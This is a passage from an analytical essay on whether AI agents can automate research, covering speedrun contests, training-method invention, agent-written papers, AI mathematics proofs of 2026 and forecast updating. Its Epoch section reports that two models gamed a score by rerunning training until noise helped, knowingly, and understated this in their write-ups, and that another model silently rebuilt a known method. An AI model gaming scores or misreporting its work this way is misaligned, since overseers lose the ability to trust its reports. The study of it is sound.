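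The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human claim was 2,600. Fable 5 cut this to 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54%, Opus 4.8 39%, GPT-5.6 Sol 36% and GPT-5.5 8%. These figures come from each model's best run, and Prime Intellect gave promising runs more time. After 24 hours, Fable 5 had closed 41% of the gap and Opus 5 36%, so much of Fable 5's final lead came from its longer run of nearly nine days.

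Almost all the models found similar ideas, but the stronger ones tested them more carefully. Weaker models abandoned an idea after one unlucky run, or treated a crash caused by their own code as evidence against it. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and retried failed ideas when the rest of the program had changed. When Fable 5 could find no more useful single changes, it tried pairs of changes that each hurt results alone but improved them together.

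No run produced a fundamentally new method. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a forum post about which research ideas AI can reach, describes a similar result. A system called TTT-Discover made a kernel used in protein-structure prediction more than 15% faster than the best human versions, but the engineers who set the task called its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

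Prime Intellect also published its failures, whereas METR (2026) warns that public reports of AI success at optimisation favour the attempts that worked.

### What a score makes possible

Good results on a scored task don't show that an agent reasons like a scientist. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) tested this with an agent that had to follow the scientific method. In each round, the agent stated a hypothesis, predicted the result, wrote and tested code, and compared the outcome with its prediction. Its task was to find short patterns in DNA that mark where certain proteins attach. The resulting algorithm scored 0.842, compared with 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It also ran 11 times as fast.

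Smith then tested ten versions of the agent, with various parts of the procedure removed. He compared them with plain sampling, which means asking the same model for many separate solutions and keeping the best. Seven of the ten versions did no better than plain sampling, and the full procedure did worse, although it used seven to eight times as many tokens. Smith concludes that automated research of this kind consists of sampling, selecting and remixing what the model learned in training. His controlled test covers mainly one problem, but it agrees with the finding of *Simple Baselines* that plain sampling can match elaborate search. If an agent's results come mostly from selection, it will do much worse without a reliable score to select by.

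Some research on AI safety has measurable goals too. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that agents at Anthropic had reduced ten alignment failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This work is closer to ordinary research than a speedrun is, because it involves changing how a model behaves, not just making a program faster. But the failures were already well characterised, so the agents didn't have to work out what was wrong or how to measure it.

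### Inventing a training method

An automatic score helps less when known techniques aren't enough to raise it. Epoch AI's InnovationEval asks agents to invent a way of post-training a language model that beats a strong existing method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the agents' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), introduced in a recent paper by human researchers. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the paper, and each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

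On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. The share fell to 15% when the comparison allowed similar training time and counted only legitimate improvements. The method also seemed to copy techniques Sol already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score, and their records show they knew this would be misleading. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. Its final write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. A laboratory using these agents would have to check every result by hand, so it would lose some of the time they saved.

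Epoch also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, so their task was to make a known method work rather than invent one. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but gave up after several poor results. Neither model matched the original paper, nor did Fable 5 when the experimenters gave it the paper's text.

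So a lack of ideas can't be the whole explanation. An agent that has the right idea but abandons it after a few bad experiments has the same problem as the weaker models in Prime Intellect's contest. Some versions of Muon and SDPO presumably failed too, and someone had to decide to keep working on them.

### Writing a publishable paper

In open-ended research, no program can grade the result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the answers. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agents couldn't look up the findings, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

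Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two research questions. One was how the personas that language models adopt are structured, and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data that a model for tables was designed to handle. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, credits for graphics chips, and full web access. They had to produce a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

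The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got a 2 and the paper on tables a 1. The second agent had tried a few signals inside the model without success and then argued that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap".

The agents did all the engineering without human help, apart from one bug in the software that ran them. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Both reviewers said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about engineering had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The trouble came later, and Kirgis and colleagues trace it to five failures:

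1. Poor judgement of what makes research publishable. The agents tested their ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings.
2. Uncreative responses to problems in the research design. When a reviewer criticised the basis of an experiment, the agents added caveats instead of designing a better one.
3. Little willingness to start again. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then stayed with its negative result, although it had 110 hours left.
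4. Poor awareness of resources. Both agents spent less than half their budget for model use, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline.
5. Drift away from instructions. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which supplied a makeshift score. These reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. But the serious objections were mixed into long lists of minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. An agent that keeps getting a "weak reject" can learn that its paper isn't good enough, but not which of many possible changes would help. FunSearch's developers avoided pass-or-fail problems for the same reason.

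Kirgis and colleagues found no significant gaming. The agents began with attractive hypotheses and reported that the evidence didn't support them. Fable 5 and Sol behaved much worse in Epoch's test, where they were trying to raise a score. The difference may come from the models or the instructions, but it suggests that an automatic score can both guide an agent and lead it to cheat.

The team gave the same question about tables to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own software. Sol improved on the earlier attempt by using a dataset with real changes, but it again ended with a weak negative result. This time it spent too fast, using up the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. It had only a few hundred dollars left when it began to write.

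### Choosing between proposals

Researchers also have to decide which ideas to pursue, often long before results exist. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how often models agree with experienced AI safety researchers about which of two research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. The researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test includes only the 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

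Fable 5 chose the researchers' favourite from each pair 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another researcher. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although both were among the leading models on other tests. With 92 pairs, the uncertainty is about 10 percentage points either way, so even Fable 5's result doesn't clearly beat guessing.

The right answers are uncertain too. The researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% before the discussions and 68% for confident judgements made afterwards. The two-point score gap then removed many close cases. TASTE therefore tests whether models share experts' clearest preferences, not whether they can predict which projects will succeed. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* found that experts' preferences can change once someone has carried out the work.

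Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions, scoring 69%. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it and too little to its other merits. If so, better instructions might close part of the gap.

### Does performance fall with the score?

Three models took part in several of these studies, which makes it possible to follow the same model from one kind of task to another:

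| Task | How it is judged | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT contest (Prime Intellect) | number of training steps | closed 82% of gap to human record | closed 36% | closed 39% |
| New training method (Owen and Bye) | automatic score, but known methods aren't enough | no improvement | 15% of human method's gain | not tested |
| Research paper (Kirgis and colleagues) | expert review | not tested | weak negative result, not graded by the original authors | two rejections |
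| Choice of proposals (Baig and colleagues) | agreement with experts | 60%; people 77%, chance 50% | near chance | no figure reported |

The results broadly fit the expected decline, but not as a steady slope. TASTE can be put on a similar scale to the first two tasks by asking how much of the distance from guessing to human performance a model covers. For Fable 5 this is

$$\frac{60 - 50}{77 - 50} \approx 37\%$$

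with a range from about zero to three-quarters because of the small sample. Sol's results fall from 36% to 15% to roughly zero. Fable 5's go from 82% to zero and then up to 37%. The percentages measure different things, so the exact sizes of these changes mean little.

Fable 5's biggest drop is between the NanoGPT contest and Epoch's task, which both have an automatic score. Computing time doesn't obviously explain the drop, since Fable 5's nine-day NanoGPT run used about 1,700 chip-hours and Epoch allowed 3,000. A more likely reason is that an agent can get far in the NanoGPT contest by combining and tuning techniques from the literature, while Epoch's task required an advance comparable to a new paper. Experiments in post-training may also cost more and give noisier results. An explicit score therefore helps most when small, familiar changes can raise it, and AlphaEvolve has also succeeded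 on problems of this kind.

None of these studies varied only how well defined the task was. A cleaner experiment would give the same agents the same problem twice, once with an evaluator and once with only a description of the goal, and have the same experts grade both sets of results. Until someone does this, part of the apparent effect could come from other differences between the studies.

### Other explanations for the decline

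The less well-defined tasks have very small samples. If an agent has probability $p$ of producing an acceptable paper, the chance that two independent papers both fail is $(1-p)^2$. Collaborators on Kirgis and colleagues' study had guessed beforehand that $p$ was about 30%, which would make two rejections 49% likely. The chance falls below 5% only when $p$ is above 78%, so the two verdicts alone rule out only a very reliable agent. The low scores and the logs provide more evidence, because the same failures appeared in both projects and again with a different model. Epoch's test is even narrower, since it compares the agents with a single human innovation.

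Small budgets are a less convincing explanation. The two unpublished papers took months of work and far more computing, but the Opus 4.8 agents left much of their allowance unused. Extra time did help Fable 5 in the NanoGPT contest, where it eventually closed twice as much of the gap as it had after the first day. Kirgis and colleagues expect that more time would have produced longer papers with the same faults, though they didn't test this. Budgets may matter more for *TASTE*. One commenter estimated that its human judges spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 had little room to think and no web search.

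The judges may also have been strict. The authors who reviewed the two papers knew that an AI had written them, and had already chosen their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that the study's core team is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. However, the AI reviewers also mostly recommended rejection, and the conference would have rejected both papers for their length alone.

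A more serious problem is that the tests compare agents with successful research. Leading conferences reject most human submissions, and nobody gave a skilled person the same question and six days to answer it. Epoch chose SDPO because it had worked, while many human attempts to invent a training method fail and never become papers. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports a rough estimate that people in the NanoGPT contest spent 16 hours on each 1% of speed-up, mostly on ideas that didn't work. The tests therefore show that agents fall short of successful research, but not how they compare with a typical week of human research. TASTE is the exception because it estimates how well other researchers would do on the same choices.

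Newer models have replaced all of those in the table, and progress on scored tasks has been fast. GPT-5.5 closed 8% of the NanoGPT gap, and its successor Sol closed 36%. Kirgis and colleagues also found that their agents wrote better papers when Opus 4.8 used more reasoning. They add that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If those limits affected Epoch's test, the result may understate what the model could have done without them. Fable 5 still led Prime Intellect's contest despite the limits.

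Newer models still fall short on ordinary research work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. In a later test, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that neither these two models nor four others met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

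OpenAI researchers gave agents longer and more complex tasks between January and August 2026, but the agents rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An agent that needs this help can still be very useful, but someone has to notice when it is going wrong.

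## Did these results foreshadow the AI discoveries that followed?

In 2026, AI systems solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the exponent of matrix multiplication, which AlphaEvolve had also worked on. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve foreshadowed these discoveries broadly, by showing that a language model could help produce new mathematics, but they were a poor guide to the method. The largest discoveries came from general-purpose language models that wrote proofs or constructed counterexamples, and evolutionary program search doesn't appear in accounts of that work.

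### From 48 multiplications to an exponent

The best possible method for multiplying two very large $n$ by $n$ matrices takes about $n^\omega$ arithmetic operations, where $\omega$ is called the exponent of matrix multiplication. The schoolbook method takes about $n^3$. The answer alone has $n^2$ entries, so $\omega$ can't be less than 2, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

A method for 4 by 4 matrices gives an upper limit on $\omega$, because each of the 16 entries can be a block of a larger matrix. Suppose the method uses $m$ multiplications. For a matrix with $n = 4^k$ rows, it replaces one large product with $m$ products of blocks a quarter as wide, and repeats this $k$ times until the blocks are single numbers. The total number of multiplications is

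$$m^k = n^{\log m / \log 4}$$

This gives the powers of about 2.81 for 49 multiplications and 2.79 for AlphaEvolve's 48. The extra additions don't change the power. The computer scientist Chris Umans told Quanta Magazine (2021) that they "sort of disappear".

As Davis pointed out in his review of AlphaEvolve, theoretical methods had already reached an exponent of about 2.37 by 2025, although they are completely impractical. To match that, a method for multiplying 4 by 4 matrices would have to use only 26 multiplications. AlphaEvolve's method set a record for one size of matrix but was nowhere near the record exponent.

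### AlphaEvolve's record for the exponent

Researchers from Google DeepMind and three universities later applied AlphaEvolve to the exponent, $\omega$. Every improvement in the previous 40 years had come from the laser method, an indirect technique for designing multiplication algorithms. The latest version of this method requires solving a huge optimisation problem. Any valid solution proves an upper limit on $\omega$, which provides a ready-made evaluator for AlphaEvolve.

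Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, first rewrote the problem so that AI chips could work on many parts of it at once. This let them handle a version with nearly 7 million adjustable numbers, up from about 25,000. They then applied techniques used to train neural networks, which lowered the old limit of 2.371339 by about 0.000097. Finally, AlphaEvolve rewrote their optimisation program. Each candidate program ran for about five hours on one chip, starting from the best solution its parent had found. This raised the total improvement to 0.000162, for a new limit of 2.371177, which the team confirmed in exact arithmetic.

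AlphaEvolve therefore contributed about 40% of the gain, and the human-built optimiser contributed the rest. The total gain was similar in size to most improvements since 1990. Dupont and colleagues expected the same approach to yield further modest gains, but thought larger ones would probably require "new mathematical ideas".

### OpenAI's proof that the exponent is 9/4

Such ideas came from another AI system within about two months. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, writes that OpenAI reported a limit below 2.258 in late September, lowered it to 9/4 (2.25) on 2 October, and released a proof on 24 November that no method can do better. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, reports that the October result came from an internal model that OpenAI did not name.

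The October proof starts from polynomial multiplication. The product of two polynomials with $a$ coefficients each has $2a - 1$ coefficients, and it can be found with only $2a - 1$ multiplications by evaluating both polynomials at $2a - 1$ points, multiplying the two values at each point, and reconstructing the product from the results. The proof shows that this operation contains a surprising amount of matrix multiplication.

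*Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026), one of several later versions of the argument, measures that amount with a quantity called value. An $n$ by $n$ matrix product has a value of $n^\omega$, which is roughly what it costs. Let $P(a,b)$ be the value of multiplying a polynomial with $a$ coefficients by one with $b$, raised to the power $3/\omega$ for convenience. Two facts about $P$ are enough:

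- Each coefficient added to one of the polynomials increases $P$ by no more than the previous one did.
- Lengthening one polynomial from $a$ to $4a - 1$ coefficients at least triples $P$.

The lengthening adds $3a - 1$ coefficients and increases $P$ by at least twice its starting value. Since the increases never grow, the first of them must be at least the average, or $2/(3a-1)$ of the starting value. Adding one coefficient to each polynomial in turn therefore multiplies $P$ by at least about $1 + 4/(3a)$, which makes $P(a,a)$ grow at least as fast as $a^{4/3}$. The value itself is then at least $a^{4\omega/9}$. It can't exceed the $2a - 1$ multiplications that the operation costs, so

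$$a^{4\omega/9} \le 2a - 1$$

For very large $a$, this can hold only if $4\omega/9$ is at most 1, which means that $\omega$ is at most 9/4.

Outside researchers quickly built on the argument. OpenAI's proof had established the limit without constructing an algorithm, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) supplied one. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) extended the result from complex numbers to methods that use only whole-number coefficients. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) proved that no combination of the same ingredients can give a limit below 9/4.

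Unlike that last result, which concerned one type of argument, OpenAI's November proof covers every possible method. Maier describes it as a 111-page proof by contradiction. It assumes that some method beats 9/4 and uses that method to repeatedly compress a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. A separate argument shows that such networks can't be compressed beyond a certain limit, which the repeated compression would exceed. OpenAI also wrote a version of the result in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

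AlphaEvolve could not have reached 9/4 by continuing with the laser method. In 2015, Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved that a wide class of variants of that method can never get below about 2.3078. The improvement by Dupont and colleagues covered about 0.13% of the distance from the 2025 record to the true value. The new result also doesn't settle the 4 by 4 case. It shows only that multiplying matrices of that size takes at least 12 multiplications, so a method with fewer than 48 may still exist.

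### Proofs and counterexamples from general models

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than $n$. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the method as "a straightforward query to a chatbot" and adds that a top mathematics journal would probably have accepted the proof if humans alone had written it.

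The Jacobian conjecture held that if a polynomial function from a space to itself stretches volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial function can undo it. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, found a counterexample with Claude Fable 5 on 19 July. Another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had suggested the problem. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

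The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, says that the important points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on a single line. If it is true, mathematicians can estimate very accurately how many prime numbers there are below a given size. Anthropic reports that an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but raised the proven minimum share of these zeros that lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

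On 20 November, Alpöge released a full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, written in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Members confirmed that the code proves the standard statement, and several independent checking programs accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors.

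Alpöge worked closely with Claude on this proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account. He had the idea of combining two techniques from a simplified "toy" problem, and he guided the work to a similar situation in the real one. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". For example, Claude suggested how long a crucial chain of constructions should be, and Alpöge expected its answer to astonish other mathematicians. His timeline covers about six weeks, starting with a related result that OpenAI had announced in October.

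Other major results came in the same months. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, discuss OpenAI's announcement on 8 September of an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, published a stronger result in November, again with heavy use of AI. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, adds that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October.

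The main results differ in method as follows:

| Result | Date | How it was found | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 matrices with 48 multiplications | May 2025 | evolutionary program search | exact evaluator |
| Unit distance conjecture disproved | May 2026 | general OpenAI model | outside mathematicians read the proof |
| Jacobian conjecture disproved | July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 with Alpöge | direct calculation |
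| Exponent at most 2.371177 | August 2026 | optimiser built by people, then evolutionary program search | exact arithmetic |
| Exponent at most 9/4 | October 2026 | unnamed OpenAI model | outside researchers re-proved it |
| Exponent exactly 9/4 | November 2026 | unnamed OpenAI model | Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis proved | November 2026 | Claude with Alpöge | Lean |

The classification is least certain for OpenAI's matrix results. A company can run a model many times and keep the best attempt. That would be a kind of search, but it would not create new programs from earlier ones.

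### How earlier judgements held up

Davis wrote in June 2025 that there was "zero evidence and little reason to expect" that AlphaEvolve would be useful for science outside mathematics. In their May 2026 report, Novikov and colleagues describe several such uses:

- **Genomics.** AlphaEvolve improved DeepConsensus, a Google model that corrects errors in DNA sequencing. Errors in detecting genetic variants fell by 30%.
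- **Electricity grids.** One hard problem is to set a grid's power flows within its physical limits. A neural network had found workable solutions in 14% of cases, and AlphaEvolve raised this to over 88%.
- **Quantum computing.** AlphaEvolve suggested circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones, which made it possible to run complex molecular simulations on Google's Willow processor.
- **Natural disasters.** Predictions of risk across 20 categories, such as floods and wildfires, became 5% more accurate.

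Davis's expectation was wrong, at least if improving scientists' tools counts as being useful for science. But in each of these projects, AlphaEvolve tried to improve a number that a computer could calculate. None required it to propose a hypothesis about genes or molecules. Aaron Wenger of PacBio, which makes sequencing instruments, says only that the better data "might enable" researchers to discover hidden disease-causing mutations. The report also mentions interpretable neuroscience models, which come closer to scientific theories, but gives no figures for them.

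Simon Frieder's prediction that people would apply AlphaEvolve only to a "narrow slice" of tasks has held up better. People have used it in many sciences, but still only on problems that someone can present as code with a score. Davis also doubted that the 48-multiplication method was of much theoretical interest. The proof of 9/4 supports him, since it starts from polynomials and does not rely on that method.

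Georgiev and colleagues judged in 2025 that AlphaEvolve was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. The results on the exponent fit that judgement too, because AlphaEvolve made a small gain within the existing framework and the large gain required a new one. A forecaster could not have predicted from that judgement that another kind of AI system would supply the insight a year later.

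Forecasters did not expect this either. Mowshowitz reports that the Metaculus forecast for when the Riemann hypothesis would be solved was about 2035 just before the announcement, and had been in the 2040s as recently as July. He cautions that many forecasters on the site rarely update their numbers, so a more considered forecast would probably have been somewhat earlier. Williams notes that Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem, a set of famous problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by the end of 2026. AlphaEvolve's record had been public for well over a year, but evidently neither it nor the discoveries of spring and summer 2026 had led many people to expect results of this size so soon.

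Benson-Tilsen had said he would be alarmed if mathematicians began to take many concepts from models' reasoning and build on them. Mathematicians clearly built on a model's argument when they reworked the 9/4 proof, but this is only one case, and he was talking about concepts rather than techniques.

### An early sign, or a different route?

Evolutionary program search can be read as an early sign of a general ability to make discoveries. The strongest support for this reading is the changing role of the language model. AlphaEvolve needed far fewer samples than FunSearch and, unlike FunSearch, did better with a stronger model. By May 2026, a single query was apparently enough to disprove a famous conjecture. A forecaster who extended this trend in 2025 would have correctly expected models to rely less on an outside search. The comparison exaggerates the change, though, because a reasoning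 model can try and reject many ideas before it answers.

The other reading is that the later advances came from different methods, so AlphaEvolve foreshadowed them but didn't cause them. The matrix results fit this reading well. AlphaEvolve improved a search confined to a method that could never have reached 9/4, and OpenAI's model used a different method. The models behind the largest discoveries also belong to OpenAI and Anthropic, so AlphaEvolve's savings at Google can't have done much to produce those discoveries.

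The second reading explains the causes more convincingly, but AlphaEvolve still has some value as a sign of what followed, because better language models explain both its improvement over FunSearch and the proofs of 2026. For a forecaster in 2025, the fact that AlphaEvolve's results depended on the quality of its model was more informative than the particular records it set. FunSearch was a weaker sign, because its results gave no reason to expect that better models would make larger discoveries.

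Critics correctly observed that AlphaEvolve could only improve scores that people had defined. Anyone who took this for a limit on language models in general would have expected them to keep finding better packings and faster programs, and would have been surprised by the proofs that followed.

### What a proof checker leaves out

FunSearch's developers left theorem proving aside because they couldn't give partial attempts an informative score. The discoveries of 2026, such as the one on the Jacobian conjecture, show that AI no longer needs such a score. Anyone can test a proposed counterexample to the conjecture by calculation, but a failed one gives little indication of whether a similar one would work.

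All these results came on problems with a definite test of success. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including parts of AI development. Yudkowsky also argues that the choice of problem matters. People had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign long before AI could attempt it, whereas earlier successes could have been famous problems that happened to be easy for AI. The proof is therefore less open to the worry about selected successes than any of AlphaEvolve's results, but it doesn't show what happens when no test exists. Williams suggests that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and that a model could solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

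Even in mathematics, a proof checker covers only part of what researchers want. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes popular films about mathematics, describes a widespread view that proofs have long served as a proxy for human understanding and lose some of that value when a machine can produce them without it. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof ran past 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao ranked three results announced the same day by how well people had "digested" them, and put the Riemann proof last. In March he had said that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics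 or a new connection between distant areas. Williams writes that the proof is too long and too rough for anyone to say yet what new ideas it offers.

A checker doesn't identify which results are important either. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's November paper contained a second major result, about how hard it is for a circuit to test whether all the items in a list are different. Earlier limits for such problems grew only in proportion to the length of the list, and the new one grows faster. The model had proved this result as a step towards the matrix result, and nobody at OpenAI noticed its importance until two outside mathematicians read the paper and pointed it out.

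Errors can also get through where no formal check exists. Maier reports that OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts in October because of a sign error. None had a Lean version. Mathematicians could at least find the mistake by reading the argument, which is quicker than the experiments biology would need.

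## How far should these results move a forecast?

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve should add only a few percentage points to most forecasters' probability that AI will soon automate research. The results are real, but they would have been almost as likely if automation were decades away as if it were close. People who were confident that language models could never discover anything new have more reason to change their forecasts.

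### Updating by likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the same observation if the hypothesis is false. To update a forecast, a forecaster expresses it as odds and multiplies by this ratio:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

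where $H$ is the hypothesis and $E$ is the evidence.

Suppose that before hearing of AlphaEvolve, a forecaster gave a 25% chance (odds of 1 to 3) to the hypothesis that AI automates most AI research by 2030. The forecaster thinks a system like AlphaEvolve had a 60% chance of appearing by 2025 if the hypothesis is true and a 50% chance if it is false. The ratio of those chances is 1.2, and multiplying the original odds by it gives 1.2 to 3, a probability of about 29%. If the chance under a false hypothesis had been 20%, the ratio would be 3 and the probability would rise to 50%.

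People disagree mainly about how likely these results would be if automation comes late, and the right value depends on why they expected it to come late. Someone who thought language models could only repeat their training data would have considered AlphaEvolve very unlikely, so the likelihood ratio is high for them. But AlphaEvolve is the kind of result to expect if the models do well wherever a program can score the results, and badly elsewhere, as others already thought.

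The second probability also caps the ratio, because the first can't exceed 100%. If AlphaEvolve had an 80% chance of appearing even in a world where automation comes late, the ratio is at most 1/0.8, or 1.25. The 25% forecast can then rise to at most 29%, no matter how impressive the discoveries are.

### What brings the ratio closer to 1

By early 2025, FunSearch had shown that evolutionary program search could make discoveries, and language models had improved a great deal since. A forecaster might reasonably have given further success a 90% chance if automation was near and an 80% chance if it was not. Because success was expected either way, it is weak evidence. The ratio of the two chances is 1.125, which raises a 25% forecast to about 27%. Failure by well-funded attempts would have been fairly strong evidence, since the ratio would have been 10% over 20%, or 0.5, and the forecast would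 have dropped to 14%.

Selection from many attempts also weakens the evidence. Imagine that a system can improve 20% of open problems of some kind if automation is near, but only 5% if it is not. One success on a problem chosen beforehand then has a ratio of 4. But if the developers try 50 problems and announce only that they improved at least one, the ratio is

$$\frac{1 - 0.8^{50}}{1 - 0.95^{50}} \approx 1.08$$

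because at least one success was very likely in either case.

Georgiev and colleagues largely avoided selective reporting by covering all 67 of their problems. Their full results are strong evidence that AlphaEvolve often succeeds on mathematical problems whose solutions can be scored. They are much weaker evidence about how soon research will be automated, because a system could succeed often on such problems whether or not automation is near.

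Counting each discovery separately also exaggerates the evidence. A forecaster who multiplied the odds by 1.2 for each of the 13 improvements in the AlphaEvolve white paper would multiply them by 10.7 in total, raising a 25% forecast to 78%. The later improvements should count for less, because the same system made all 13 and anyone would have expected more after the first few.

A forecaster may also have already counted this evidence as part of a measured trend. Google had used some of AlphaEvolve's improvements for months before announcing them. Cole Wyeth, the sceptic who became less sure of the limits of language models, thought this showed that AI companies had a form of self-improvement well before the public heard of it. But he also noted that any effect on the pace of AI progress might already be part of the trends that forecasters extrapolate, in which case they shouldn't expect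 a further speed-up. The 1% reduction in Gemini's training time is too small to change a forecast much, even if it is counted twice. Double counting is a bigger risk with coding agents, which have had larger effects.

Later evidence also reduces how far AlphaEvolve should move a forecast. A forecaster who has already accounted for the AI proofs of 2026, and for METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, learns almost nothing more from AlphaEvolve. By December 2026, the additional likelihood ratio from AlphaEvolve is very close to 1.

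### What published forecasts rely on

Several published forecasts give AlphaEvolve little or no weight. In May 2026, Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, estimated a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a leading AI model will be able to train its own successor without human involvement. He gave a 30% chance for the end of 2027. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, but he based the forecast mainly on public information. He names neither FunSearch nor AlphaEvolve, and relies instead on trends such as these:

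| What it measures | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes half the time (METR) | 30 seconds (2022) | about 12 hours (2026) |
| Fixing problems in real software (SWE-bench) | 2% (2023) | 93.9% (2026) |
| Reproducing the results of papers from their code (CORE-Bench) | 21.5% (2024) | 95.5% (2025) |
| Machine-learning competitions (MLE-bench) | 16.9% (2024) | 64.4% (2026) |

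In his essay, he lists several projects in which language models write or improve kernels, but warns that kernels are unusually suited to AI because the results are easy to check. He also discusses a benchmark in which AI agents post-train small language models. The best agents scored 25% to 28% in April 2026, compared with 51% for the versions that AI companies' own researchers had trained.

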